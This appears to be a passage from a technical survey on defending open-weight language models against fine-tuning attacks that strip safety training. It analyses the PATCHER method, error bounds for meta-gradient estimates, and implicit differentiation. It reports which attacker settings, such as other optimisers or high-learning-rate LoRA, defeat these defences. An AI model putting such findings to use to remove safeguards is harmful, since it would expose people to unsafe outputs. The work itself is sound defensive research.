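where L_def is the prediction loss on safe answers to harmful prompts and w is 0.5. The first term trains the model to stay safe after the attack, and the second keeps the released model safe. As θ changes, θ + v changes with it, so the defender always evaluates the attack at a fixed displacement from the current weights.

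Training uses 15,000 updates but only 4,500 attack steps, whereas a new 300-step attack for every update would have required 4.5 million steps. In the developers' tests, PATCHER took 2.25 hours, compared with one hour for ordinary safety training, partly because each update evaluates the loss at two sets of weights.

The developers applied PATCHER to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, and then attacked it by updating all its weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 maths problems. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the attack succeeded 18.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% after ordinary safety training. PATCHER also did better than TAR and Booster in this test.

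Reusing an attack can harm the model when the weight w is large. Raising w from 0.1 to 1 steadily reduced the attack's success, but at 1 the model could become incoherent. At large w, the model's loss on safe answers became much lower at θ + v than at θ. A plausible explanation is that 1,000 updates against one fixed vector let the model specialise in that vector at the expense of θ, the weights the developer will release.

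Some of the protection carries over from one attack vector to the next. Each simulated attack used new random batches of harmful data, yet the loss on safe answers rose more slowly in later rounds.

### Bounds on PATCHER's gradient error

PATCHER's developers justify long simulated attacks with the bound on the relative error σ introduced earlier:

σ ≤ η M₋ T_test + η M₊ G (T_test − T_train) + terms of order η².

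As before, M₋ and M₊ limit the curvature of the attacker's and the defender's loss, and G the ratio of their gradients. The proof assumes that ηM₋ and ηM₊G are below one, and it has three steps:

1. Each factor I − ηH_t leaves a vector with at least 1 − ηM₋ of its length. One can therefore invert the factor, and the inverse lengthens a vector by at most 1/(1 − ηM₋). Undoing all T_test factors turns the exact meta-gradient back into the plain gradient at the end of the real attack. The two differ by at most (1 − ηM₋)^(−T_test) − 1, relative to the exact one.
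2. Each attack step moves the weights by η times the attacker's gradient, so it changes the defender's gradient by at most a fraction ηM₊G. Over the steps that the defender does not simulate, the total change is at most (1 − ηM₊G)^(−(T_test − T_train)) − 1, relative to the plain gradient at the end of the attack.
3. Combining the two differences gives σ ≤ (1 − ηM₋)^(−T_test) (1 − ηM₊G)^(−(T_test − T_train)) − 1. Expanding this for small η gives the linear formula.

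A second bound covers reuse. Suppose the simulated and real attacks both have T steps, the defender uses the same learning rate as the attacker, and one attack vector serves for R updates. Then

σ ≤ (1 − ηM₋)^(−T) − 1 + η² M₋ M₊ T R + terms of order η³.

The first part is the error of the first-order estimate with a fresh attack vector. The η² term is the error added by reusing an attack vector, and it comes from multiplying three quantities. Over R updates, the original weights move by about ηR times the length of the defender's gradient. The correct attack vector changes by at most about ηM₋T for each unit of that movement. The defender's gradient changes by at most M₊ for each unit of error in the attack vector.

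If the attack Jacobian were exactly the identity, the attack vector would be the same from every starting point, and a defender could reuse it forever. Reuse and the first-order estimate therefore both treat the Jacobian as the identity. The first-order estimate does so for an infinitesimal change in the weights, while reuse does so over the whole distance the model moves in R updates.

The second-order term from reuse can grow as large as the leading term, ηM₋T. The ratio of the reuse term to the leading term is ηM₊R, which reaches 1 when R = 1/(ηM₊). Reuse can therefore matter even at a small learning rate if the number of updates is large enough.

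### When the bounds are informative

An estimate of zero has a relative error of one. If the bound σ on the relative error is below one, the estimate lies within 90 degrees of the exact gradient, and a small enough update will reduce the post-attack loss. With a bound above one, the estimate can point in the opposite direction, so even a small update may increase the loss.

The first term alone can raise the bound above one, even when the two attacks are equally long. If ηM₋ = 0.01, the linear formula reaches one after 100 steps and the full bound after 69. At 2,000 steps, the linear formula gives 20, while the full bound exceeds 500 million.

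The error can reach the full bound. When the attacker's loss has curvature M₋ in every direction, the attack shrinks the exact gradient almost to zero, while the first-order estimate stays the same length but still has the right direction. σ combines errors in length and direction, although a defender can often correct the length by adjusting a learning rate or a loss weight.

The bound is therefore most useful for attacks that make little progress toward the minimum. Along the direction of greatest curvature, an attack with ηM₋T_test = 1 still has 37% of the original distance to the minimum left. By the time an attack converges in that direction, the linear formula exceeds one.

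The bounds also assume plain gradient descent, whereas PATCHER's experiments use AdamW for both attack and defence. With 2,000 steps of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the first term would stay below one for any M₋ under 50. But AdamW divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients, so for a weight whose gradients are around 10⁻⁴, it behaves roughly like gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1. For the first term to stay below one at that rate, M₋ would have to be below 0.005. The PATCHER paper does not report the curvatures or gradient sizes needed to evaluate the bound for its models.

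### Testing the bounds against PATCHER's results

PATCHER gave little protection with 50 simulated attack steps and improved quickly as the developers increased the number to 300, with diminishing gains beyond that. The developers see the early improvement as support for the first bound, but the size of the improvement does not fit the bound well. The real attack took 2,000 steps, so going from 50 to 300 reduced T_test − T_train by only 13%, from 1,950 to 1,700. The bound also falls at a constant rate until T_train reaches T_test, so it does not predict diminishing returns at 300.

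The developers suggest that differences between the training and test data limit the benefit of longer simulations. Another possible explanation is that the 300-step simulation already included a similar number of harmful examples to the real attack. The simulation used only harmful examples, in batches of four, for a total of 1,200. Only a fifth of the examples in the real attack were harmful, so the model saw about 1,600 harmful examples in 2,000 steps.

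Tests with longer attacks also suggest that the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. PATCHER's advantage over ordinary safety training stayed about the same when the attacker trained for more steps on the same data, but shrank when the attacker used more examples. The developers suspect that a larger dataset produces more varied attack paths, including some that the simulated attacks did not cover.

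To test reuse, they varied the number of updates for each attack vector. These are the success rates of the attack on three sets of harmful prompts:

| Updates per attack vector | AdvBench (%) | BeaverTails (%) | HEx-PHI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.8 | 13.9 | 16.6 |
| 500 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 26.5 |

Going from 200 to 500 updates changed the results by less than the 4.6-point variation between random seeds that the developers report for AdvBench at 1,000 updates. Going from 500 to 1,000 weakened the defence on all three sets. This is consistent with the second bound, in which the error from reuse starts small and grows with R. But frequent refreshing also exposes the model to more varied attacks for a given number of updates, which could reduce the success rate even if stale vectors caused no error in the gradient.

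A parallel version of PATCHER uses even older attacks. It runs attack and defence at the same time on separate GPUs, so the model has already changed when an attack finishes. The defender forms the new vector v by subtracting the current weights from the attacked weights. The sum θ + v equals the old attacked copy, which contains none of the defender's progress since the attack began. Attack success was 19.0% on AdvBench, almost the same as before, but on BeaverTails it rose from 18.1% to 26.1%. This version used 500 attack steps instead of 300, so the longer simulation may have offset some of the harm from staleness. Running in parallel cut training time by 31% and roughly doubled total memory use.

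Changing the attacker's optimiser or learning rate sometimes weakened the defence more than using a stale vector did. Across the three prompt sets, the standard AdamW attack succeeded about 21% of the time. Replacing AdamW with RMSProp, a related optimiser, raised this to 44.9%, while Muon, a newer one, lowered it to 4.0%. When the attacker trained a LoRA adapter at five times the usual learning rate, the success rate exceeded 60%. The developers propose adding simulated attackers with other optimisers and learning rates, which would make the objective more realistic without changing how PATCHER estimates its gradient.

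## Implicit differentiation

The methods so far either backpropagate along the attack's path or replace part of it with the identity. Implicit differentiation needs only the point where the attack ends. If the attack has converged, the gradient of its loss is zero there, and this condition determines how the end point moves when the problem changes slightly.

### The implicit function theorem

Suppose a loss f depends on the weights φ and on some other quantity u, such as the strength of a penalty. Training finds the weights φ*(u) that minimise f, where the gradient of f with respect to φ is zero. The gradient must still be zero at the new minimum after a small change in u, so its total derivative with respect to u is zero too:

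H (dφ*/du) + M = 0, and therefore dφ*/du = −H⁻¹M.

H is the Hessian of f with respect to φ. M contains the mixed second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes when u changes and φ stays fixed. If f is smooth enough and H is invertible at a solution, the implicit function theorem guarantees that φ*(u) exists and has this derivative near that solution.

For example, let f = ½(φ − 3)² + ½uφ². At u = 0.5 the minimum is φ* = 2, where H = 1.5 and M = 2, so dφ*/du = −M/H = −4/3. Solving for the minimum directly gives φ* = 3/(1 + u), whose derivative at u = 0.5 is also −4/3.

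Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, used the implicit function theorem to tune the training settings of neural networks. In one test they tuned a separate penalty for every weight of an image classifier, more than 50 million penalties. The method's memory use does not grow with the number of training steps. However, it only works for settings that change the training loss, so it cannot tune the learning rate.

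### Why the derivative vanishes for released weights

Implicit differentiation does not provide a useful gradient for the original weights, from which the attack starts. The attacker's loss L_att(φ) depends only on the current weights φ, so M, its mixed second derivative with respect to φ and the original weights, is zero. If H, the Hessian of L_att with respect to φ, is invertible, the attack Jacobian is therefore zero, and so is the meta-gradient. This is the limiting case of the vanishing gradients that unrolling produces.

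Language models usually have far more weights than the attack data can determine, so the minimum is not unique. In *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022) point out that H is then singular and many Jacobians satisfy the equation. They choose the smallest, which is again zero when M is zero. But the result of gradient descent from the original weights has a different Jacobian. With two weights and L_att = ½x², an attack from (x, y) ends at (0, y), so any change to y survives the attack in full. The smallest solution misses these changes, which are the ones a defender would want to make.

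The loss may also have several minima. Arbel and Mairal (2022), in *Non-Convex Bilevel Games with Critical Point Selection Maps*, handle this by treating the end point as a function of both the starting point and the loss. For example, if L_att = (x² − 1)², an attack with small steps ends at 1 when it starts from x = 0.1 and at −1 when it starts from x = −0.1. The derivative of the end point with respect to the starting point is zero at both starts, so a defender cannot use it to move the starting point across the boundary at x = 0.

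Freezing part of the model gives the attack's end point a nonzero derivative with respect to the frozen weights. If L_att = ½(x + y)² and the attacker trains only x, the attack ends at x = −y. The attacker's loss depends on the frozen weight y, so the implicit function theorem correctly gives dx/dy = −1. If the attacker can update every weight, implicit differentiation needs the end point to depend on the starting weights in some other way.

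### Tying the attacker to the start

Rajeswaran and colleagues added such a link in *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*. Their method, implicit MAML, penalises the distance between the trained weights and the starting weights. In a defence, the simulated attacker would minimise

L_att(φ) + (λ/2)|φ − θ|²,

where λ now sets the strength of the tie. At the minimum,

∇L_att(φ) + λ(φ − θ) = 0, or φ = θ − ∇L_att(φ)/λ.

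This resembles a single attack step with learning rate 1/λ, except that the gradient comes from the end of the step. Let J be the attack Jacobian and H the Hessian of L_att at φ. Differentiating with respect to θ gives J = I − HJ/λ, so J = (I + H/λ)⁻¹. This matrix is symmetric, and the meta-gradient is

∇F(θ) = (I + H/λ)⁻¹ ∇L_def(φ).

Along a direction with curvature h, the attack multiplies a small change by 1/(1 + h/λ). This factor is 1 where the loss is flat (h = 0), 1/2 where h = λ, and 2 where h = −λ/2.

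### Which attacks the tie can represent

Few attackers add this penalty deliberately, but stopping early has a similar effect. For K steps of gradient descent with learning rate η, the surviving share of a change is (1 − ηh)^K, which is about 1 − ηKh when ηKh is small. The tie gives the same result if λ = 1/(ηK). The approximation gets worse as the attack lengthens. This table uses that value of λ and gives the share of the original change that remains, for ηh = 0.01 and ηh = −0.01:

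| Attack steps | Positive curvature, gradient descent (%) | Positive curvature, tied attack (%) | Negative curvature, gradient descent (%) | Negative curvature, tied attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 91 | 110 | 111 |
| 64 | 53 | 61 | 189 | 278 |
| 500 | 0.7 | 17 | about 14,500 | no minimum |

A tie is therefore a reasonable model of an attack when ηK, the product of the learning rate and the number of steps, is small. A small learning rate alone is not enough, because λ depends on the product. Under gradient descent, 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ require the same λ as 100 steps at 2 × 10⁻⁴.

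The penalty tying the attacker's weights to θ cannot represent an attacker who trains to convergence without a penalty, or one who resumes training after an early stop, the threat that Zloczower and colleagues emphasise. Ordinary weight decay cannot replace this penalty because it pulls the weights towards zero instead of θ. AdamW also fits poorly, because it rescales the step for each weight while the penalty treats all weights alike. Rajeswaran and colleagues note that λ could be a vector or a matrix, which would allow a separate penalty strength for each weight, but the defender would still have to choose the values.

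### Computing the inverse

The defender only has to solve Ax = g for the vector x, where A = I + H/λ and g = ∇L_def(φ), rather than invert A.

The conjugate gradient method finds x by minimising ½x·Ax − x·g. Each iteration uses one Hessian-vector product and moves x in a new direction that doesn't undo earlier progress. Starting from x = g and running no iterations gives the first-order estimate. The number of iterations needed grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the tied loss. A stronger tie brings this ratio closer to one.

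In Rajeswaran and colleagues' linear test problem, a small permanent error remained with two iterations but not with five. They also trained models to identify new handwritten characters from a choice of 20 after seeing one example of each. Implicit MAML with gradient descent reached 94.5% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for full MAML and 89.4% for the first-order version. On a harder set of photographs, all three scored between 48% and 49%, and the differences were within the margin of error.

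Implicit differentiation uses much less memory than unrolling. In the character task, unrolling filled a 12-gigabyte GPU after about 16 steps, while implicit MAML's memory use stayed constant as the number of steps grew. For an 8-billion-parameter model, conjugate gradient needs about four working vectors in addition to the original and attacked weights. Together these take 192 gigabytes in 32-bit precision, excluding activations, compared with 6.1 terabytes for the saved states of 64 Adam steps.

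Another way to solve the system is the Neumann series, a matrix version of the geometric series:

A⁻¹g = α[g + (I − αA)g + (I − αA)²g + …].

The series converges only if α is small enough and A has positive curvature in every direction. Suppose h = 2λ, so that A multiplies by 3 and the correct answer is one third of g. With α = 1, the first four partial sums are 1, −1, 3 and −5 times g, and the series diverges. With α = 0.5, they are 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.3125 times g, which approach one third of g.

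Lorraine and colleagues proved that summing the first i terms of the series is equivalent to backpropagating through i training steps at the converged weights. The series needs less memory because it reuses the final weights instead of storing the training path. In a tied attack, truncated backpropagation also becomes usable because the penalty brings the original weights θ into every attack step. The last few steps then carry information about θ, which makes the exponential bound of Shaban and colleagues useful.

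Neither solver is clearly better. On a small linear network, Lorraine and colleagues found that the Neumann series eventually gave a more accurate direction, but conjugate gradient always had a smaller distance error. When they learned how to distort training images for a larger classifier, conjugate gradient was unstable and did no better than replacing the inverse with the identity. Test accuracy was 94.1% with the identity, 94.6% with three Neumann terms and 92.6% with no tuning. Both solvers can be numerically unstable, according to *Nystrom Method for Accurate and Scalable Implicit Differentiation* (2023).

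### Unfinished attacks and negative curvature

The formula assumes that the attack has reached the minimum of the tied loss. Rajeswaran and colleagues bound the error when it has only come within a distance δ of that minimum and the solution of the linear system is off by δ′:

error ≤ (2λρB/μ² + λL/μ) δ + δ′.

Here μ is the smallest curvature of the tied loss, ρ limits how fast the attacker's Hessian changes, B limits the gradient of L_def, and L limits its curvature. The bound requires μ to be positive and δ to be less than μ/(2ρ). The first term comes from evaluating the Hessian at the wrong point, and the second comes from evaluating the defender's gradient there.

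A defender can estimate δ from the gradient of the tied loss at the end of the attack, because δ is at most the length of that gradient divided by μ. If the simulated attack had no tie, the bound does not apply, and multiplying by (I + H/λ)⁻¹ is only a heuristic adjustment to the first-order estimate.

Negative curvature makes the problem harder. The smallest curvature of the tied loss, μ, is λ plus the most negative curvature of L_att. If λ = 1 and the most negative curvature is −0.9, μ is only 0.1, and the ρ term is a hundred times larger than at μ = 1. At a curvature of exactly −λ, the inverse does not exist. Below −λ, the formula reverses the sign of the defender's gradient, multiplying it by −2 at a curvature of −1.5λ, for example. In this case, conjugate gradient loses its guarantee because the function it minimises has no minimum, and the Neumann series diverges.

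Such a point is not a minimum of the tied loss. Arbel and Mairal explain that a small change in the loss can move the end of an attack far from it, so the derivative may not exist. Gradient descent run to convergence avoids these points from almost every start, but an attack that stops early can end at one. Raising λ above the strongest negative curvature removes the problem but weakens the simulated attack.

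Arbel and Mairal also show how to combine unrolling with the implicit formula. For a tied attack, the defender backpropagates through the last few steps, adding up the direct effect of θ on each. This leaves a vector u, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the point where backpropagation stops. Truncation would discard u, but their correction adds (I + H/λ)⁻¹u to account for all the earlier steps. Once the attack has converged, the result is exact for any number of unrolled steps, provided that the linear system is solved accurately.

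### Two attacks instead of a linear system

In *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees*, Chayti and Jaggi obtain the same gradient without second derivatives. They add a small multiple ν of the defender's loss to the attacker's objective and solve

φ_ν = the minimiser of νL_def(φ) + L_att(φ) + (λ/2)|φ − θ|².

The gradient of this objective is zero at φ_ν. Differentiating that condition with respect to ν, at ν = 0, gives

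∇L_def(φ) + (H + λI)(dφ_ν/dν) = 0.

Rearranging shows that ∇F(θ) = −λ(dφ_ν/dν). The defender can therefore run the attack twice with slightly different objectives and compare the end points. There are two versions:

- The forward estimate is −λ(φ_ν − φ_0)/ν.
- The symmetric estimate is −λ(φ_ν − φ_(−ν))/(2ν).

The 2021 paper *A contrastive rule for meta-learning* had already used both forward and symmetric differences. According to the paper, when the solutions are exact, the error is proportional to ν for the forward difference and to ν² for the symmetric one.

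For example, in a one-weight model with L_att = ½φ², L_def = ½(φ − 1)², λ = 1 and θ = 1, the exact meta-gradient is −0.25. With ν = 0.1, the forward estimate is −0.238 and the symmetric estimate is −0.2506.

A smaller ν would reduce these errors if the attacks converged perfectly. In practice each end point is off by up to some δ, and dividing by ν magnifies the discrepancy. In the example, an error of 0.001 in one end point changes the forward estimate by 0.01 when ν = 0.1, but by 1 when ν = 0.001, which is four times the gradient itself. Chayti and Jaggi balance the two sources of error:

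| Estimate | Best choice of ν | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | proportional to δ^(1/2) | proportional to λδ^(1/2) |
| Symmetric | proportional to δ^(1/3) | proportional to λδ^(2/3) |

If δ is one millionth, these rates give biases of one thousandth and one ten-thousandth, ignoring constant factors. Both biases approach zero as the attacks converge, whereas the bias of the first-order estimate remains. Both attacks should use the same batches of data, as with Booster's gradient difference.

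The guarantees require the tied loss to curve upward in every direction, and the symmetric rate also needs bounded higher derivatives. To ensure the upward curvature, Chayti and Jaggi assume that λ is larger than any curvature of the attacker's loss, and part of the proof assumes that it is at least twice the largest curvature. When λ is exactly twice the largest curvature, the attack Jacobian multiplies every change by a factor between two thirds and two. The simulated attacker can then undo at most a third of any small change, while a strong real attack can undo nearly all of it.

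The experiments were small. On a simple three-class classification task, the method reached about 95% accuracy, close to full MAML, while first-order MAML stayed below 55%. In a test with small transformers, it used about as much memory as first-order MAML. Using it in a defence would at least double the computation needed to simulate attacks. Nobody appears to have tried it on a large language model.

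### An auditor who leaves the weights alone

The closest use of implicit gradients in unlearning defends against an auditor rather than an attacker who tampers with the model. In *Adversarial Machine Unlearning*, Di, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried to make an image classifier forget part of its training data. They simulated an auditor who queries the model and trains a second classifier, a linear support vector machine, to distinguish the model's outputs on forgotten images from its outputs on images outside its training data. The defender adjusts the model to preserve its accuracy and make the auditor fail.

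The gradient has to pass through the auditor's training. That training is a convex problem, so the implicit function theorem applies to its optimality conditions. Standard software differentiates these equations, and the computation required grows with the cube of the size of the auditor's problem.

Di and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 by making a model forget a random tenth of its training images. The auditor guessed correctly 52.0% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a model retrained without those images and 52.2% for the best rival method. Test accuracy was 89.4%, below the retrained model's 92.9%. When the task was to forget an entire class, no method was consistently best.

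Implicit differentiation works here because the model's weights determine the auditor's training data, so the auditor's loss depends on them and M is not zero. The auditor also trains a small separate classifier and never changes the model. A fine-tuning attacker instead starts from the released weights and overwrites them, and the attacker's loss is not convex. Success against the auditor is therefore weak evidence of resistance to fine-tuning.

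A limited search of arXiv found no defence against fine-tuning that uses implicit gradients, though it may have missed one. Memory is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since the 192 gigabytes estimated above would fit on the eight 80-gigabyte GPUs that Tamirisa and colleagues used for TAR, with room for activations. A defender would still have to run each simulated attack close to convergence while tying the model's weights to their starting values, a restriction that a real attacker can ignore.

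## When each estimate is accurate and when it misleads

A model with two weights is enough to compare the estimates, because a reader can work out each one by hand.

### A worked example

Let the attacker's loss be L_att = ½x² + 0.005y². Its curvature is 1 along x and 0.01 along y, and its minimum is at (0, 0). The attacker starts from the released weights (1, 1) and runs K = 64 steps of gradient descent with learning rate η = 0.05. The defender wants the attacker's loss to be high after the attack, so L_def = −L_att.

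Each attack step multiplies x by 0.95 and y by 0.9995, so the attacked weights are (0.038, 0.968). The attacker has almost reached the minimum along x and has barely moved along y. The harmful loss has fallen from 0.505 to 0.0054, and 87% of the remaining loss comes from y.

In general, a weight that starts at distance s from the minimum, along a direction with curvature h, ends at (1 − ηh)^K s. The loss there is ½h(1 − ηh)^(2K) s², and its derivative with respect to s is

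exact component: h(1 − ηh)^(2K) s.

The first-order estimate is the slope at the attacked weights:

first-order component: h(1 − ηh)^K s.

The exact component contains the factor (1 − ηh)^K twice. One factor appears because the slope is gentler near the minimum, where the attack ends. The other is the attack Jacobian, which shrinks any change the defender makes. The first-order estimate omits the Jacobian.

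The table shows the direction in which each method would move the released weights. The last column gives the rise in post-attack harmful loss from a small step in that direction, as a share of the rise from an equally long step along the exact gradient. This share is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The implicit rows use the tie strength λ = 1/(ηK) = 0.3125.

| Method | x | y | Angle from exact | Share of possible gain (%) |
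|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, 64-step attack | 0.0014 | 0.0094 | 0° | 100 |
| First-order | 0.0375 | 0.0097 | 67° | 39 |
| Truncated, last 8 steps | 0.0249 | 0.0096 | 60° | 50 |
| Truncated, last 32 steps | 0.0073 | 0.0095 | 29° | 88 |
| Truncated, last 56 steps | 0.0021 | 0.0094 | 4° | over 99 |
| Implicit correction after the 64-step attack | 0.0089 | 0.0094 | 35° | 82 |
| Implicit gradient of a tied attack | 0.0567 | 0.0094 | 72° | 31 |
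| Exact, 8-step attack | 0.4401 | 0.0099 | 80° | 17 |

All the methods give nearly the same gradient in y, but they differ in x, where the first-order estimate is 27 times too large. A defender who takes a first-order step of length 0.1 moves x by 0.097 and y by 0.025. The attack shrinks the change in x to 0.004 but leaves a change of 0.024 in y. Most of the step is in x, which the attacker quickly restores, and the smaller movement in y produces 63% of the benefit.

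The exact gradient for an 8-step attack is further off than the first-order estimate for the full attack. This is the short-horizon bias described earlier. In this example, the first-order estimate for 64 steps equals the exact gradient for 32 steps, since both contain (1 − ηh)^64. Backpropagating through the last 32 of the 64 steps gives the exact gradient for a 48-step attack.

The two implicit rows differ because the correction uses the real end point of the attack, while the tied attack uses a weaker one that leaves 24% of x in place instead of 4%. Reducing λ to 0.039 makes the tied attack match the real one along x and lowers the angle to 4°. But the defender would have to know how far the real attack gets in the sharp direction to choose that value.

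### How the error accumulates

A small enough step helps at any angle below 90°, including 67°, but the errors of successive steps add up. Suppose the defender can move the weights only up to some distance R from the minimum, as a crude stand-in for limiting the damage to general ability. Repeated first-order updates increase x faster than y, so eventually the whole distance R lies along x, whereas with exact updates it lies along y. The harmful loss after the attack is then 0.0007R² with first-order updates and 0.0047R² with exact ones, almost seven times as much.

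Fallah and colleagues showed that first-order training can settle at a point where the exact meta-gradient is not zero. *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Beikmohammadi, Khirirat and Magnússon, 2026) extends this result to agents that share a starting policy and each adapt it with one gradient step of size α. In its two-agent example, the exact meta-gradient at that point is about 0.157α for small α. It is zero if there is only one agent or if the agents' objectives have the same curvature there.

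### Sharp, flat and downward-curving directions

Along any direction of a quadratic attack loss, the exact component equals the first-order component multiplied by (1 − ηh)^K. This holds whatever loss the defender uses, so the ratio depends only on the attack:

| ηh | Attack steps | Exact component divided by first-order component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 1 |
| 0.0005 | 64 | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 64 | 0.038 |
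| 1.98 | 64 | 0.27 |
| 1.98 | 63 | −0.28 |
| −0.05 | 64 | 22.7 |

The first-order estimate is nearly exact in flat directions. Its error is about 10% when ηhK is 0.1 and zero when h is zero, because the attacker never moves the weights along a perfectly flat direction. If L_def = −L_att, such a direction is useless to the defender, whose loss is flat there too. A different defender loss, such as one that rewards refusals, may still have a slope in that direction. Any protection gained there would survive the attack, and the first-order estimate of its gradient would be correct.

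The first-order estimate is too small in directions of negative curvature. The attacker's loss forms a ridge there, and the attack moves downhill from it, so the defender wants to start as close to the top as possible. With ηh = −0.05, the attack magnifies a small shift of the starting point almost 23-fold. The estimate leaves out that factor but still has the right sign. If the worked example had a third direction like this, it would dominate both the full gradient and the estimate, so the two would point almost the same way. The error would matter more once the defender balanced the post-attack loss against general ability, because the estimate would give the ridge too little weight.

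The first-order estimate can also have the wrong sign. When ηh is between 1 and 2, each attack step carries the weight past the minimum to a closer point on the other side. The exact component contains an even power of 1 − ηh, so it stays positive, which means that starting farther from the minimum still leaves the attacker with a higher loss. If K is odd, the first-order component contains an odd power and is negative, so the defender moves the weight towards the minimum and helps the attacker. For ηh = 1.5 and three steps, the exact component is 0.016h and the first-order estimate is −0.125h.

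Such errors usually become negligible over a long attack, but not if ηh is close to 2. With η = 0.05, a curvature of 39.6 gives ηh = 1.98. Adding one direction with this curvature to the worked example and running 63 steps would give a first-order component of about −11, hundreds of times larger than the other two. The update would then lower the harmful loss instead of raising it. PATCHER's error bound excludes this case by assuming that η is below the reciprocal of the largest curvature.

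How often language models train this close to the limit depends on the settings. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang et al., 2026) compared a quadratic approximation of the loss with real pre-training runs of models of up to 787 million parameters. Once negative curvature was compensated for, the quadratic was typically stable at the learning rate in use but diverged at a slightly higher one, so the sharpest directions were close to the limit. The effect disappeared when the learning rate was small enough or the batches were small. Many fine-tuning attacks use small learning rates and small batches, which would keep them away from the limit, but an attacker can choose a high learning rate.

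With momentum, the sign can reverse at much lower curvature. Suppose the attacker in the worked example steps along a running average of gradients, m ← 0.9m + 0.1∇L_att, as Adam does but without its rescaling. The average still contains old gradients when x reaches the minimum, so x overshoots. x is negative from step 48 to step 110, and after 64 steps it is −0.036. The first-order estimate is then (−0.036, 0.0097), while the exact gradient is (0.0013, 0.0095). The angle between them is 83°, and the x component of the estimate has the wrong sign, although ηh is only 0.05. With this running average, x overshoots whenever ηh is above about 0.026.

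### Danskin's theorem

In one setting, the gradient at the attacked weights is exactly right although the attacker does respond to the defender. Suppose the attacker chooses a displacement v from a set S, and the defender minimises the worst result:

φ(θ) = the maximum of L_def(θ + v) over v in S.

Let v* be the worst displacement. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, states that if v* is unique,

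∇φ(θ) = ∇L_def(θ + v*).

The right-hand side is the first-order estimate. The theorem requires S to be closed, bounded and independent of θ, and L_def to have a continuous gradient. It holds because v* is already the attacker's best choice, so a slight adjustment to v* cannot, to first order, raise the loss. When the defender changes θ, the attacker may readjust v, but this does not affect the derivative.

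Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the theorem to justify adversarial training of image classifiers on slightly altered pictures. They also concluded that stepping against the gradient at any worst-case attack, unique or not, lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* gives a counterexample, which shows that this can fail when several attacks are equally bad. If two such attacks have gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2), a small step against the first gradient lowers the first loss at a rate of 5 but raises the second at a rate of 3, so the worst-case loss rises. A small step along (−1, 0) would lower both.

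Even with a unique worst attack, the first-order estimate is exact only if three premises hold:

- The attacker maximises the defender's own loss.
- The attacker reaches the maximum.
- The set of available displacements does not depend on the weights.

### The attacker has a different goal

A fine-tuning attacker minimises L_att, the prediction loss on harmful answers. The defender's loss, L_def, is usually different, such as the entropy of the predictions in TAR or the loss on safe answers in PATCHER. The attacker's choice is then optimal for L_att but not for L_def, so readjusting v can change L_def to first order.

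The resulting error can leave the estimate perpendicular to the exact gradient, even when the attacker reaches the best possible point and the available displacements are fixed. Suppose L_att = ½(x + y)², and the attacker can move x by any amount up to 10 but cannot change y. From (1, 1) the attacker moves x to −1, where L_att is zero. The defender wants x to be small after the attack, so L_def = ½x². The estimate is the gradient of L_def at the attacked weights, (−1, 0), so a step along it changes only x. But the attacker sets x to −y from any starting point within reach, so the post-attack loss is ½y² and the exact gradient is (0, 1).

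*Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) splits the gradient for image classifiers in the same way. One part is the direct effect of the classifier's weights on its loss, with the altered image held fixed. The other part, which ordinary adversarial training omits, is the weights' effect on the loss through the attacker's choice of alteration. The paper's method, which keeps both parts, correctly classified 48.8% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, compared with 45.5% for a standard fast method. The two methods also construct their attacks differently, so the extra part of the gradient may not explain the whole gain.

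Sharpness-aware unlearning avoids the mismatch by assuming that the attacker maximises the forget loss. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker may use the ordinary fine-tuning loss instead.

### The attacker stops before the maximum

In the worked example, L_def = −L_att, so the attacker and defender have opposite goals. The first-order estimate is still 67° off because the attacker stops after 64 steps, with most of the distance along y left to cover.

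Running the attack to completion would satisfy the premise but would not help the defender, because the attacker would reach the minimum from any starting point, making both the true gradient and its estimate zero. As the attack approaches the minimum, the absolute difference between the two gradients shrinks to zero, but the relative error grows. Along x, the estimate is 27 times too large after 64 steps and about 710 times too large after 128.

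Research on altered images has a milder version of this problem. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem "does not strictly apply" when the attacker's problem is solved only approximately, but that adversarial training works well in practice. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), however, warns that the gradient can mislead if the attack is far from optimal, and that people often stop attacks early.

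Attacks on images tend to get close to the maximum loss. Madry and colleagues found that attacks from different random starts ended at similar losses. When they trained a CIFAR-10 model against 7-step attacks, lengthening the test attack to 20 steps lowered its accuracy only from 50.0% to 45.8%. Each pixel can change only slightly, so a few steps exhaust most of the attacker's options. Fine-tuning has no such limit, and the attacker stops when the budget runs out or the model is harmful enough.

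### The reachable weights depend on the starting point

When an attacker alters an image, the limit on how much each pixel can change doesn't depend on the classifier's weights. A fine-tuning attacker is instead limited by the number of training steps, and how far those steps move the weights depends on the gradients at each step.

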